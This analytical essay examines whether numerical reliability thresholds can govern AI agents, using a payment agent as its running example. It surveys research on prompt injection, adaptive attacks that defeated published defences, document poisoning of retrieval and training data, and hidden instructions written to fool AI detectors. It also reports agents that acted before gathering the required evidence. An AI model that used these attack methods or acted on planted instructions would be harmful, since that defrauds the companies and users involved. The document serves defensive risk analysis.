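Recall predicts accuracy just as well when the search engine stays the same and the agent changes. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents and found a correlation of 0.99 between recall and accuracy. Searching more did not by itself improve accuracy. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, scored 74% with a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38% with a median of 33. Six agents are too few for a precise correlation, but the pattern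 also held within individual questions, where agents were usually right if they retrieved a page with the answer and almost never right if they missed it.

A recall figure from one collection may mean little in another. In *CORE* (2026), accuracy was well above recall on a collection where many documents state the same facts, because an agent needs only one of those documents. The best search method can also differ between collections. BM25 did much better than newer methods on the short-answer questions in *SAGE* (2026). In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), which used questions about long records of past conversations, plain keyword search also beat embedding search for every agent tested, as long as the results went straight into the agent's context. Changing the program that runs the model mattered about as much as changing the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in one program and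 76.7% in another.

### Documents that an agent finds but doesn't use

An agent can have a document in its search results without reading it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two agents 20 results per search instead of five. Recall of the pages containing the answer rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by 0.5, with a margin of error of more than five points.

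They then placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents still opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. Nemotron gained less partly because it often kept searching for an answer it already had. In 19 of 51 runs, it used up its 20 rounds and returned nothing.

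Liu and colleagues' results also separate these two kinds of failure. For five of their six agents, 52% to 64% of errors occurred when the agent had never retrieved a page with the answer. In the rest, it had retrieved one and still failed. A recall requirement should therefore count the passages that reach the agent's context, not the pages in a list of results.

### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed testing instead whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. They call the context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

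A language model can classify context as sufficient or insufficient without being given the right answer, so a company could run this check while the agent is working. Gemini 1.5 Pro's classifications matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The table shows how five models responded to the 52 examples with insufficient context.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
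| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

Retrieved text can make a model less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of the questions in one set when it had no documents, but on only 18.6% when it had some. Training didn't easily fix this. After Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", it abstained on about 2% of a set of multi-step questions, down from 12%.

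These models date from 2024, but newer ones still vary widely. Pagadala and colleagues gave four open-weight models passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Gemma 4 answered anyway in 42% of cases, Qwen3.5 in 44%, gpt-oss-120b in 67% and Nemotron in 99%, and the answers were mostly wrong. The test was hard because three-quarters of the prompts also repeated a wrong answer the model had given earlier. When the passages contained the answer and the prompt did not repeat an earlier wrong one, three of the models were right about 94% to 97% of the time and Nemotron 73%.

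An agent can also decide when to stop searching by checking whether its evidence is sufficient. *HALT* (2026) describes 511 questions on which an agent had stopped before finding all the evidence it needed. Requiring the agent to continue until the evidence was complete raised the share of exactly correct answers from 16.2% to 32.3%. Continuing until the search budget ran out gave a slightly lower 31.1%. The gain was 26.2 points on questions where the agent found the missing evidence and only 2.7 points on the others, so additional searching helped mainly when it found that evidence.

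A rule that stops the agent whenever context is insufficient would also block some correct answers. On the larger question sets in Joren and colleagues' study, leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context, because they guessed correctly or had learned part of the answer in training. Losing those answers matters less for payments, where a company would not want its agent to guess an account number.

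More seriously, sufficient context can be false, because the definition requires only that the text support an answer. An old bank record is sufficient context for deciding where to send money, even if the account details have since changed.

### Distractors and long contexts

Some irrelevant passages are more misleading than others. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how misleading each passage is and found the measure robust across models. Training models on the most distracting passages improved their accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with ordinary training data. Precision doesn't capture these differences because it counts all irrelevant passages equally.

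Returning more documents increases the chance of finding the right one but also adds distractors. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), accuracy rose up to three results per query, then fell from four onwards as less relevant documents came in. The best number will depend on the search engine and the model.

An agent can perform poorly with a long context even when that context contains everything it needs. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on customer service tasks at a simulated bank with 698 policy and product documents. GPT-5.2 completed 33% of the tasks when its prompt contained only the documents needed for each task, and about 12% when its prompt contained all 698. Recall was 100% both times, but precision fell from 100% to about 3%, since an average task needs 19 of the documents. When GPT-5.2 had to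 search for the documents itself, it completed 23% to 26% of the tasks.

### Outdated and conflicting documents

By 2024, work such as Wu, Wu and Zou's *ClashEval* had shown that a wrong document can override an answer the model would otherwise get right. The documents in that work were often artificial. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used guidance that had once been correct. It collected 317 reversals of guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policies, and measured how often one outdated document made a model wrong on a question it had answered correctly without help. This measure is close to an override rate.

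When given the document without an instruction to trust it, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of cases, so they could generally use what they read.

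Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates help. They showed models the same old document twice, once with a current date when its advice still applied and once with a later date when it no longer did. The dates alone changed the answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on whether the information was in a sentence or a table. Smaller models improved less.

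Age and validity are different properties. A supplier's account number may still be correct after ten years, or wrong a day after someone confirmed it. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the harm from outdated ones by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

Searches often return old and new documents together. According to *HoH* (2025), models did fairly well with only current passages, but adding outdated ones substantially reduced their accuracy. Models did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant information. A sufficiency check should catch some of these conflicts, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory context as insufficient unless the text resolves the contradiction. It would not catch an outdated document returned on its own.

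### When the outcome is an action

*τ-Knowledge* is one of the few experiments that vary retrieval and then score the agent's actions instead of its answers. The agent must find a bank's rules and use its tools to change customer accounts, and it succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. The table averages results over six model configurations from early 2026.

| How the agent gets documents | Tasks completed | Searches per task |
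|---|---|---|
| Only the needed documents, in the prompt | 32.2% | None |
| Command-line search of files | 19.2% | 14.5 |
| Embedding search, two versions | 16.9% and 17.1% | About 10 |
| BM25 | 17.0% | 11.4 |
| No documents | About 2% | None |

BM25 did as well as embedding search, unlike on *BrowseComp-Plus*. Shi and colleagues suggest that agents often make up for a weaker search engine by searching more. Even with perfect retrieval, two-thirds of tasks failed, so no recall threshold could have made these agents reliable. A change that helps under perfect retrieval may not help in practice. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), which uses the same 97 tasks, reorganising the agent's workflow had opposite effects under perfect retrieval and embedding search.

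The completion rate doesn't distinguish a harmful action from an unfinished task. Lin, Cao and colleagues come closer to measuring harm in *From Evidence to Action* (2026). They took 43 cases in which an agent should gather evidence and then act once, for example by issuing a refund, and made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs they completed. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent also called the tool that should have returned the record, although it may sometimes have acted before calling it. Warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

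Agents were deterred more by a record that contradicted the action than by a missing record. A contradicting record reduced the probability of acting by 55 to 70 percentage points on 22 of the cases, while a missing record reduced it by 37 to 45 points on the full set. Agents also became more cautious when the requester said someone had already checked the missing record, perhaps because the claim drew attention to the gap.

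In the study's main test, agents that attempted a single action did so before gathering all the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time. When they gathered it first, nine of the ten configurations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. The benchmark counts every early action as a failure, even if the action is correct, so these figures don't measure how often acting early does damage.

### Setting a threshold for recall, age or sufficiency

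A company could set a minimum recall for the documents that should stop a payment. Suppose 5% of invoices have such a document, like the warehouse's message, and the agent pays whenever it doesn't see one. The rate of bad payments is then 5% times the share of these documents that the search misses. To keep that rate at or below one in 1,000, the search can miss at most 2% of them, so recall must be at least 98%. By the rule of three, finding the document in all of 150 independent test cases would support that claim. An average recall of 98% over all documents would not, because the search could still miss every document that should stop a payment. The company also has to measure recall in advance, since the agent can't tell during a payment what its search has missed.

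A maximum age limits how many records are out of date. If 2% of suppliers change banks each year, and the company confirms every account at least once every 18 days, at most about one record in 1,000 will be outdated. But age is a poor guide to whether a particular record is wrong, and an explicit end date is much better if someone has entered one.

Sufficiency is probably the best predictor of failure on an individual task. It explains why agents fail on questions where they never find the answer, why the gains in *HALT* depended on finding the missing evidence, and why a decisive passage helped the agents tested by Pagadala and colleagues more than a longer list of results. None of these experiments compares recall, age and sufficiency on the same tasks, so ranking sufficiency first is a judgment.

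For a narrow task, software could enforce sufficiency by checking for a list of required records and refusing the payment if one is missing. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a company shouldn't leave this check to the agent. The software also needs to check that each record is valid, because the furniture maker's old bank record would pass the first check until someone recorded that the account had closed in March.

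## What deliberate attacks do to a quality threshold

The 98% recall requirement depends on the search missing the warehouse's messages more or less at random. A dishonest supplier who knows that the chairs arrived broken can make the search miss the warehouse's message, for instance by filling the file with routine emails about the order until that message drops out of the top results. For this payment, the company could then not rely on the recall it measured last month.

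Engineers can treat a sensor's error rate as a property of the sensor and its operating conditions. Ice may block a Pitot probe and cause a false airspeed reading, but the blockage isn't timed to do the most damage. An attacker chooses which input to falsify, when to do it and what the false input contains.

Deliberate attacks affect both factors in the simple formula for failure, which multiplies the share of inputs that are wrong by the share of those that the agent adopts. The attacker sets the first by deciding how many forgeries to send, and raises the second by looking for wording that leads the agent to adopt them. A company can avoid measuring the second factor by assuming the worst case, that its agent adopts every quiet error, but it still needs a stable value for the first.

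Deliberate attacks also raise the loss per failure. Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a month, averaging $12,000, and tolerates one bad payment among them. If a clerk's typing error causes the bad payment, the expected loss is about $12,000. A thief who can read a supplier's mail will wait for a large invoice. If the largest is $400,000, the same failure rate costs the company 33 times as much.

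### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try more than once. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

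If an agent becomes ten times as resistant, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Those extra attempts are much less of an obstacle to someone sending emails than to a burglar.

Measured results don't follow the formula exactly. The next table compares the formula with three sets of results for Anthropic's models, all without extra safeguards against injection. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from a February 2026 VentureBeat report, and the Opus 5 figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1.

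| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The measured figures are lower because p is an average over tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has broken 87% of the first half and none of the second. That is 43% overall, compared with the 63% that the formula gives for p = 1%. Differences in difficulty between tasks always lower the result.

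An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the agent does. Each refusal helps the attacker choose what to try next, so p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, rises over repeated attempts. If each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success and the attacker learns enough from them to raise the chance to 5% for each of the next 50, the probability of at least one success is about 95%.

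The company may not see most of these attempts. A thief can buy access to the same model, practise against it privately, and send the company only the version that works. The number of suspicious emails in the mailbox is then a poor estimate of n, and the first email may have a much higher chance of success than the average measured in any test.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

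Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted an attack to each of 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. The automated attacks ran in a loop, proposing texts, scoring how well each one worked and revising the best.

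Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences change the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's task. On AgentDojo, prewritten attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks against one of these two defences and 178 against the other.

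Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large amounts of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. A thief trying to steal $12,000 might give up sooner. The 12 defences they tested also didn't include systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which are designed to limit what can happen if an attacker fools the model. The results are evidence against relying on a model or a filter to recognise attacks, but they don't show that every defence fails.

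A US government test found a similar gap. According to *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked an agent in a version of AgentDojo in 2025. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best newly adapted one succeeded 81% of the time. The Center developed its attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the improvement didn't come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks.

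### Success rates in late 2026

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives unusually detailed figures. The table shows its results without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection.

| Test | How the attacks were made | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed set that had worked on several models | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of at least one success |
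| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Program optimised on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Fixed set developed against an older Claude model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Program optimised on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios |

Attacks on the same model therefore succeed anywhere from less than 0.1% to more than 50% of the time, depending on the task and the attacker. A company that used the first row as its agent's failure rate would be assuming that attackers use only old attacks.

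Gray Swan, a security company, collects attacks through public competitions. In one, competitors had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and Gray Swan reports that they succeeded against every model at least once in more than 272,000 attempts. On the company's benchmark, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These figures appear in an Anthropic document, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

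The clearest evidence on adaptation comes from the coding test, which Anthropic reports for two versions of the same attacking program. Gray Swan trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. The models, the 40 scenarios and the 200 attempts per scenario stayed the same. The last column gives the figures with probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

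| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold with the stronger attacker, although the model had not changed. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it did much worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. Even with probes, the stronger attacker eventually succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for every model. Anthropic considers this attacker better placed than a real one because it could train on the test scenarios and had 200 tries, which real attackers rarely get without someone noticing.

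Low attack success rates on a fixed test can also be short-lived. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the rate on the new version was 4.8%. With Opus 5's safeguards off, attackers succeeded against it in seven of a different set of 110 browser scenarios.

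The rule of three can't turn the zero result into an upper limit on the true rate, because that would require future attacks to resemble the 129 in the test. If they did, the limit would be about 2.3%. Testers can estimate how often suppliers change banks from a random sample of suppliers, but they can't randomly sample the attacks that people will invent next year.

Newer models have continued to improve on these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers but remained weaker on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

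Comparing developers is harder because they test injection in different ways, as VentureBeat found when it compared four developers' safety documents in June 2026. One difference that matters for agents is where the attack enters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Salbego's *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive test that isolates one variable at a time. Such a test could show whether two published rates differ because of the models or because of the testing methods.

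### Planted documents

These rates all concern planted instructions, but a model that ignores such instructions may still accept false claims in its inputs. Attackers given 15 attempts reached a success rate of 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. But Opus 4.8 was one of the strong models that adopted roughly half of the wrong answers in Yang and colleagues' search test.

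An attacker can try to make an agent believe something false by adding documents to the collection it searches. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five documents to a collection of millions for each question they targeted. Each document had to rank highly in a search for that question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. The models gave that answer about 90% of the time.

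Five false documents planted in a collection of five million make up one millionth of it. A requirement that 99.99% of the documents be correct would allow 500 wrong ones, a hundred times as many as the attacker needs. The share is so small because it counts millions of documents unrelated to the question. If the agent reads the top five results and all five are the attacker's, everything it reads on that question is false.

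Later work reduced the number further. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that adds only one document per question. In a 2026 test by Ahmed and colleagues, a single outdated document made GPT-5.5 abandon most of its correct medical answers, which suggests that one document may be enough even without special design. However, they gave the document directly to the model, so an attacker would still have to get it into the search results.

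Auditing a random sample is very unlikely to find so few documents. If an auditor reads 50,000 of the five million documents, or 1%, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the attacker's five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With the sample of 300 that worked well for verified bank accounts, the chance is 0.03%. The auditor would also have to recognise the planted document as false.

Something similar happens in training, although training text isn't an input in the sense used here. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that attackers needed roughly the same number of malicious documents, about 250, to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

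A limit on planted documents therefore has to be a count, applied to what the agent reads about one question. RobustRAG's guarantee has this form when it covers an attacker who controls at most one of ten retrieved passages, so it would not cover five planted documents. Because one person can write many documents, the corruption budget is a number of parties instead. For the furniture maker's file, who can add a document matters more than how many of the documents are correct.

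### Attacks outside the laboratory

Planted instructions are still rare on the web as a whole. Researchers analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. Many of the instructions came from a small number of templates. An agent that opened 100 random addresses a day would open one of these pages about once every three years.

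However, agents don't open pages at random, and attackers choose where to put their text. A mailbox that receives invoices is a much more attractive target for a thief than an average web page. The figure may be useful for a low-stakes research agent, but a company can't use it as the fault rate for its payments.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts that the internet services company found on its own platform in March 2026. They contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems and get malicious code past an AI model checking for it. Cloudflare's researchers then planted their own instructions in varying amounts to measure the effect on different models' judgment.

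In the campaign against OpenClaw's marketplace, by contrast, users installed the malicious add-ons themselves. A low share of bad items offers little reassurance here, because anyone who installs one malicious add-on is exposed, however many harmless ones the marketplace contains.

More attacks may follow. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. Researchers have also demonstrated many attacks that nobody is known to have used. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four from a period of about ten days in July. In one, the security company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's email and calendar, because Claude's extension didn't check that a click had come from the user.

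### How aviation handles false satellite signals

Defenders of thresholds can reply that aviation also faces attacks and still uses numerical requirements. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so it is easy to notice, but spoofing imitates the signal and can go unnoticed. Neither occurs at a stable rate. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August.

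The protection level offers no defence against a good spoofer, because a consistent set of false signals can produce a small protection level around a false position. EGNOS's ground stations may not detect the attack either, because they are elsewhere and receive the real signals.

Crews instead rely on detecting the attack and switching to a fallback. An inertial navigation system calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations and rotations, without any outside signal. If the satellite position suddenly jumps 50 kilometres and the inertial position doesn't, the crew can stop using the satellite receiver and navigate with ground radio beacons. When no fallback exists, the operation stops. In April 2024, interference made two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turn back to Helsinki. Finnair then suspended the route for about a month while the airport set up an approach that didn't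 need GPS.

On this view, the numerical requirement covers ordinary faults, and a separate detector checks whether that requirement's assumptions still hold. The invoice agent could work the same way: it would pay automatically while its inputs looked normal, and the company would switch to phone calls when it detected an attack.

This reply is stronger than the formula for repeated attempts suggests, because detection can limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, triggers an alarm with probability d, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the company closes the channel at the first alarm, the probability that the attacker ever succeeds is

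s / (s + d),

however many emails the attacker was prepared to send. With s = 1% and d = 50%, this is about 2%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without an alarm. The advantage is smaller if the attacker can return under another name or practise elsewhere first. Practising raises s and lowers d together.

There is some evidence that detection works for agents. In 2025, Anthropic tested its browser safeguards with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The old safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced them to 1.4%. In 2026, Anthropic combined probes on incoming text with a second check that can block the agent's actions. With both in place, no attack on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios. But the attackers had developed those attacks against an older model rather than the combined safeguards,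 and Nasr and colleagues warn about this kind of test.

The comparison with aviation is weakest for the detector. A spoofer can't transmit false accelerations to an inertial navigation system, but a probe reads the same email as the agent, so an attacker can write the email to deceive both. The scripts that Cloudflare found targeted a detector. An agent's nearest equivalent to the inertial system is a trusted anchor, such as a verified list of accounts, which an email can't change.

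An inertial system is a good check on GPS only while it stays independent of it. On some aircraft, the inertial system takes regular corrections from GPS, so a spoofed signal can also corrupt the position that should have exposed it. Similarly, a clerk who copies an account number from an email into the bank record can corrupt the record the company uses to check such emails.

The fallback model also needs protection. When Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks detect a risky request, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came through those requests and none through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the latter may have been the easier cases.

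Calling the number in the signed contract is a better fallback, but it is slow, and an attacker can trigger calls on purpose. The company expected to make about 20 calls a month for new bank details. Someone who sends 1,000 suspicious invoices may get no money but can keep the accounts department on the phone for weeks while genuine suppliers wait.

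## Whether agents can tell that their inputs are bad

The company would need far fewer phone calls if its agent could tell which invoices were suspicious. Aircraft can use satellite signals that are poor fairly often, as long as the crew almost always learn of it in time. The receiver warns them by withdrawing its guidance when the protection level exceeds the alert limit.

An agent has no protection level, but it can show doubt, for example by remarking that a result looks odd or by giving a low confidence score when asked. Whether such a signal could serve as a monitor depends on its detection rate, which is the share of bad inputs that trigger it, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of good inputs that do. If 1% of bank records are wrong, the agent acts on every error it doesn't flag, and the company tolerates one bad payment in 1,000, the detection rate must be at least 90%.

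### What agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured both rates in 1,920 trials with six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In each pair, one model reasons at length before acting and the other doesn't. The agents worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as a file system and a travel booking site.

In most trials, a program introduced one fault. Three kinds of fault were obvious: a timeout, a missing tool, and an error rejecting a parameter's name. In the fourth kind, there was no error message, and the tool returned a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. A separate model read the tool's output and the agent's next message, without being told whether there was a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the output as a problem. Its judgments matched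 a human reader's in 86% of the cases both judged.

| Tool output | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

The first figure matters least, because an ordinary program can detect every timeout without asking the agent. The second, 58.8%, has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points and may overstate how often agents notice wrong values. If they raise unrelated complaints about 26.8% of all outputs, they would reach 58.8% by noticing only about 44% of the wrong values.

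The third figure, the false-alarm rate, is high enough that acting on every alarm would be expensive. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 invoices if the invoice agent had the same rates and the company phoned the supplier whenever the agent doubted a bank record.

| Share of records that are wrong | Wrong records missed | False alarms | Phone calls per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 241 | 5 |
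| 1% | 4 | 265 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 268 | 456 |

With 1% of records wrong, the company would make about 271 calls and still pay four wrong accounts. The calls might be worth making, since each error caught saves $12,000, but they wouldn't meet the requirement of at most one wrong payment. The agent also reads three documents for each invoice. If it has an independent 26.8% chance of doubting each correct document, it will raise a false alarm on 61% of invoices whose documents are all correct.

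In Kraishan's 450 matched comparisons, reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the other model in their family. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but were no more likely to recover from the fault. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that reasoning made Qwen3 models adopt fewer errors. The difference may be because Kraishan counted only what agents wrote, so a model that noticed an error without mentioning it counted as missing it. Kraishan also compared only three pairs of models, which is too few to settle whether reasoning helps.

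### Reminders and compulsory checks

Kraishan also told the two Claude models to briefly check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 60.6% of quiet failures without this instruction and 59.6% with it.

Yang and colleagues' more specific prompts, by contrast, lowered adoption of errors by up to about ten points. Their agents could often check the result, for example by doing a sum themselves, whereas an agent in a simulated file system can't know in advance what a file contains. The studies also measured different outcomes. An agent that silently replaces a wrong sum with the right one has avoided adopting the error, but Kraishan's method wouldn't count it as having noticed.

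In a study of mathematical agents, a compulsory check worked much better than a reminder. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 problems and a set of calculation tools. In half the trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. The table shows how often the agent's final answer was right when it had received the wrong result.

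| Checking policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory review before submitting | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The optional methods did worse mainly because agents often didn't check. Under the three policies with some form of review, agents that checked their work in any way were right in 126 of 128 trials. Under the two optional policies, agents that didn't check were right in only 12 of 31. The overall success rate combines these cases:

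P(right) = P(check) × P(right | check) + P(no check) × P(right | no check)

When the fresh reviewer was available, agents checked in 68.5% of trials and were right in all of them. They were right in 35.3% of the remaining trials, which makes about 80% overall. Requiring the check in every trial would raise the total to 100% if checked trials kept the same success rate. They might not, because agents may choose to check when an error is already easy to see.

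During the compulsory review, each model wrongly challenged a correct result in only one of 31 trials, but with so few trials, the true rate could be about 15%.

The conditions were favourable because the models could solve most of the problems without a tool and each fault disappeared after one call. In 11 of the 55 trials with a compulsory review, the agent repeated the call and received the correct result. An invoice agent can't recalculate a supplier's account number the way it can redo a multiplication.

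### Calibration and discrimination

A company can have an agent report its confidence in its answers instead of waiting for it to flag bad inputs. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose an agent reads account numbers from ten invoices. It states 90% confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% in the other five, of which two are right. Its expected calibration error is

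5/10 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

A second agent states 60% confidence in all ten answers and also gets six right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which four are wrong. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

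| Measure | First agent | Second agent | Perfect score | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | – |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0 | – |

For monitoring, discrimination matters more than calibration. If an agent's confidence is always ten points too high, a company can subtract ten, but no similar correction works for an agent whose confidence is the same for every invoice.

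### Confidence after a search

The kind of tool affects how confident an agent is in its mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with and without tools on questions it got wrong either way. The table gives its average confidence in those answers.

| Test | Tool | Without the tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
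| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

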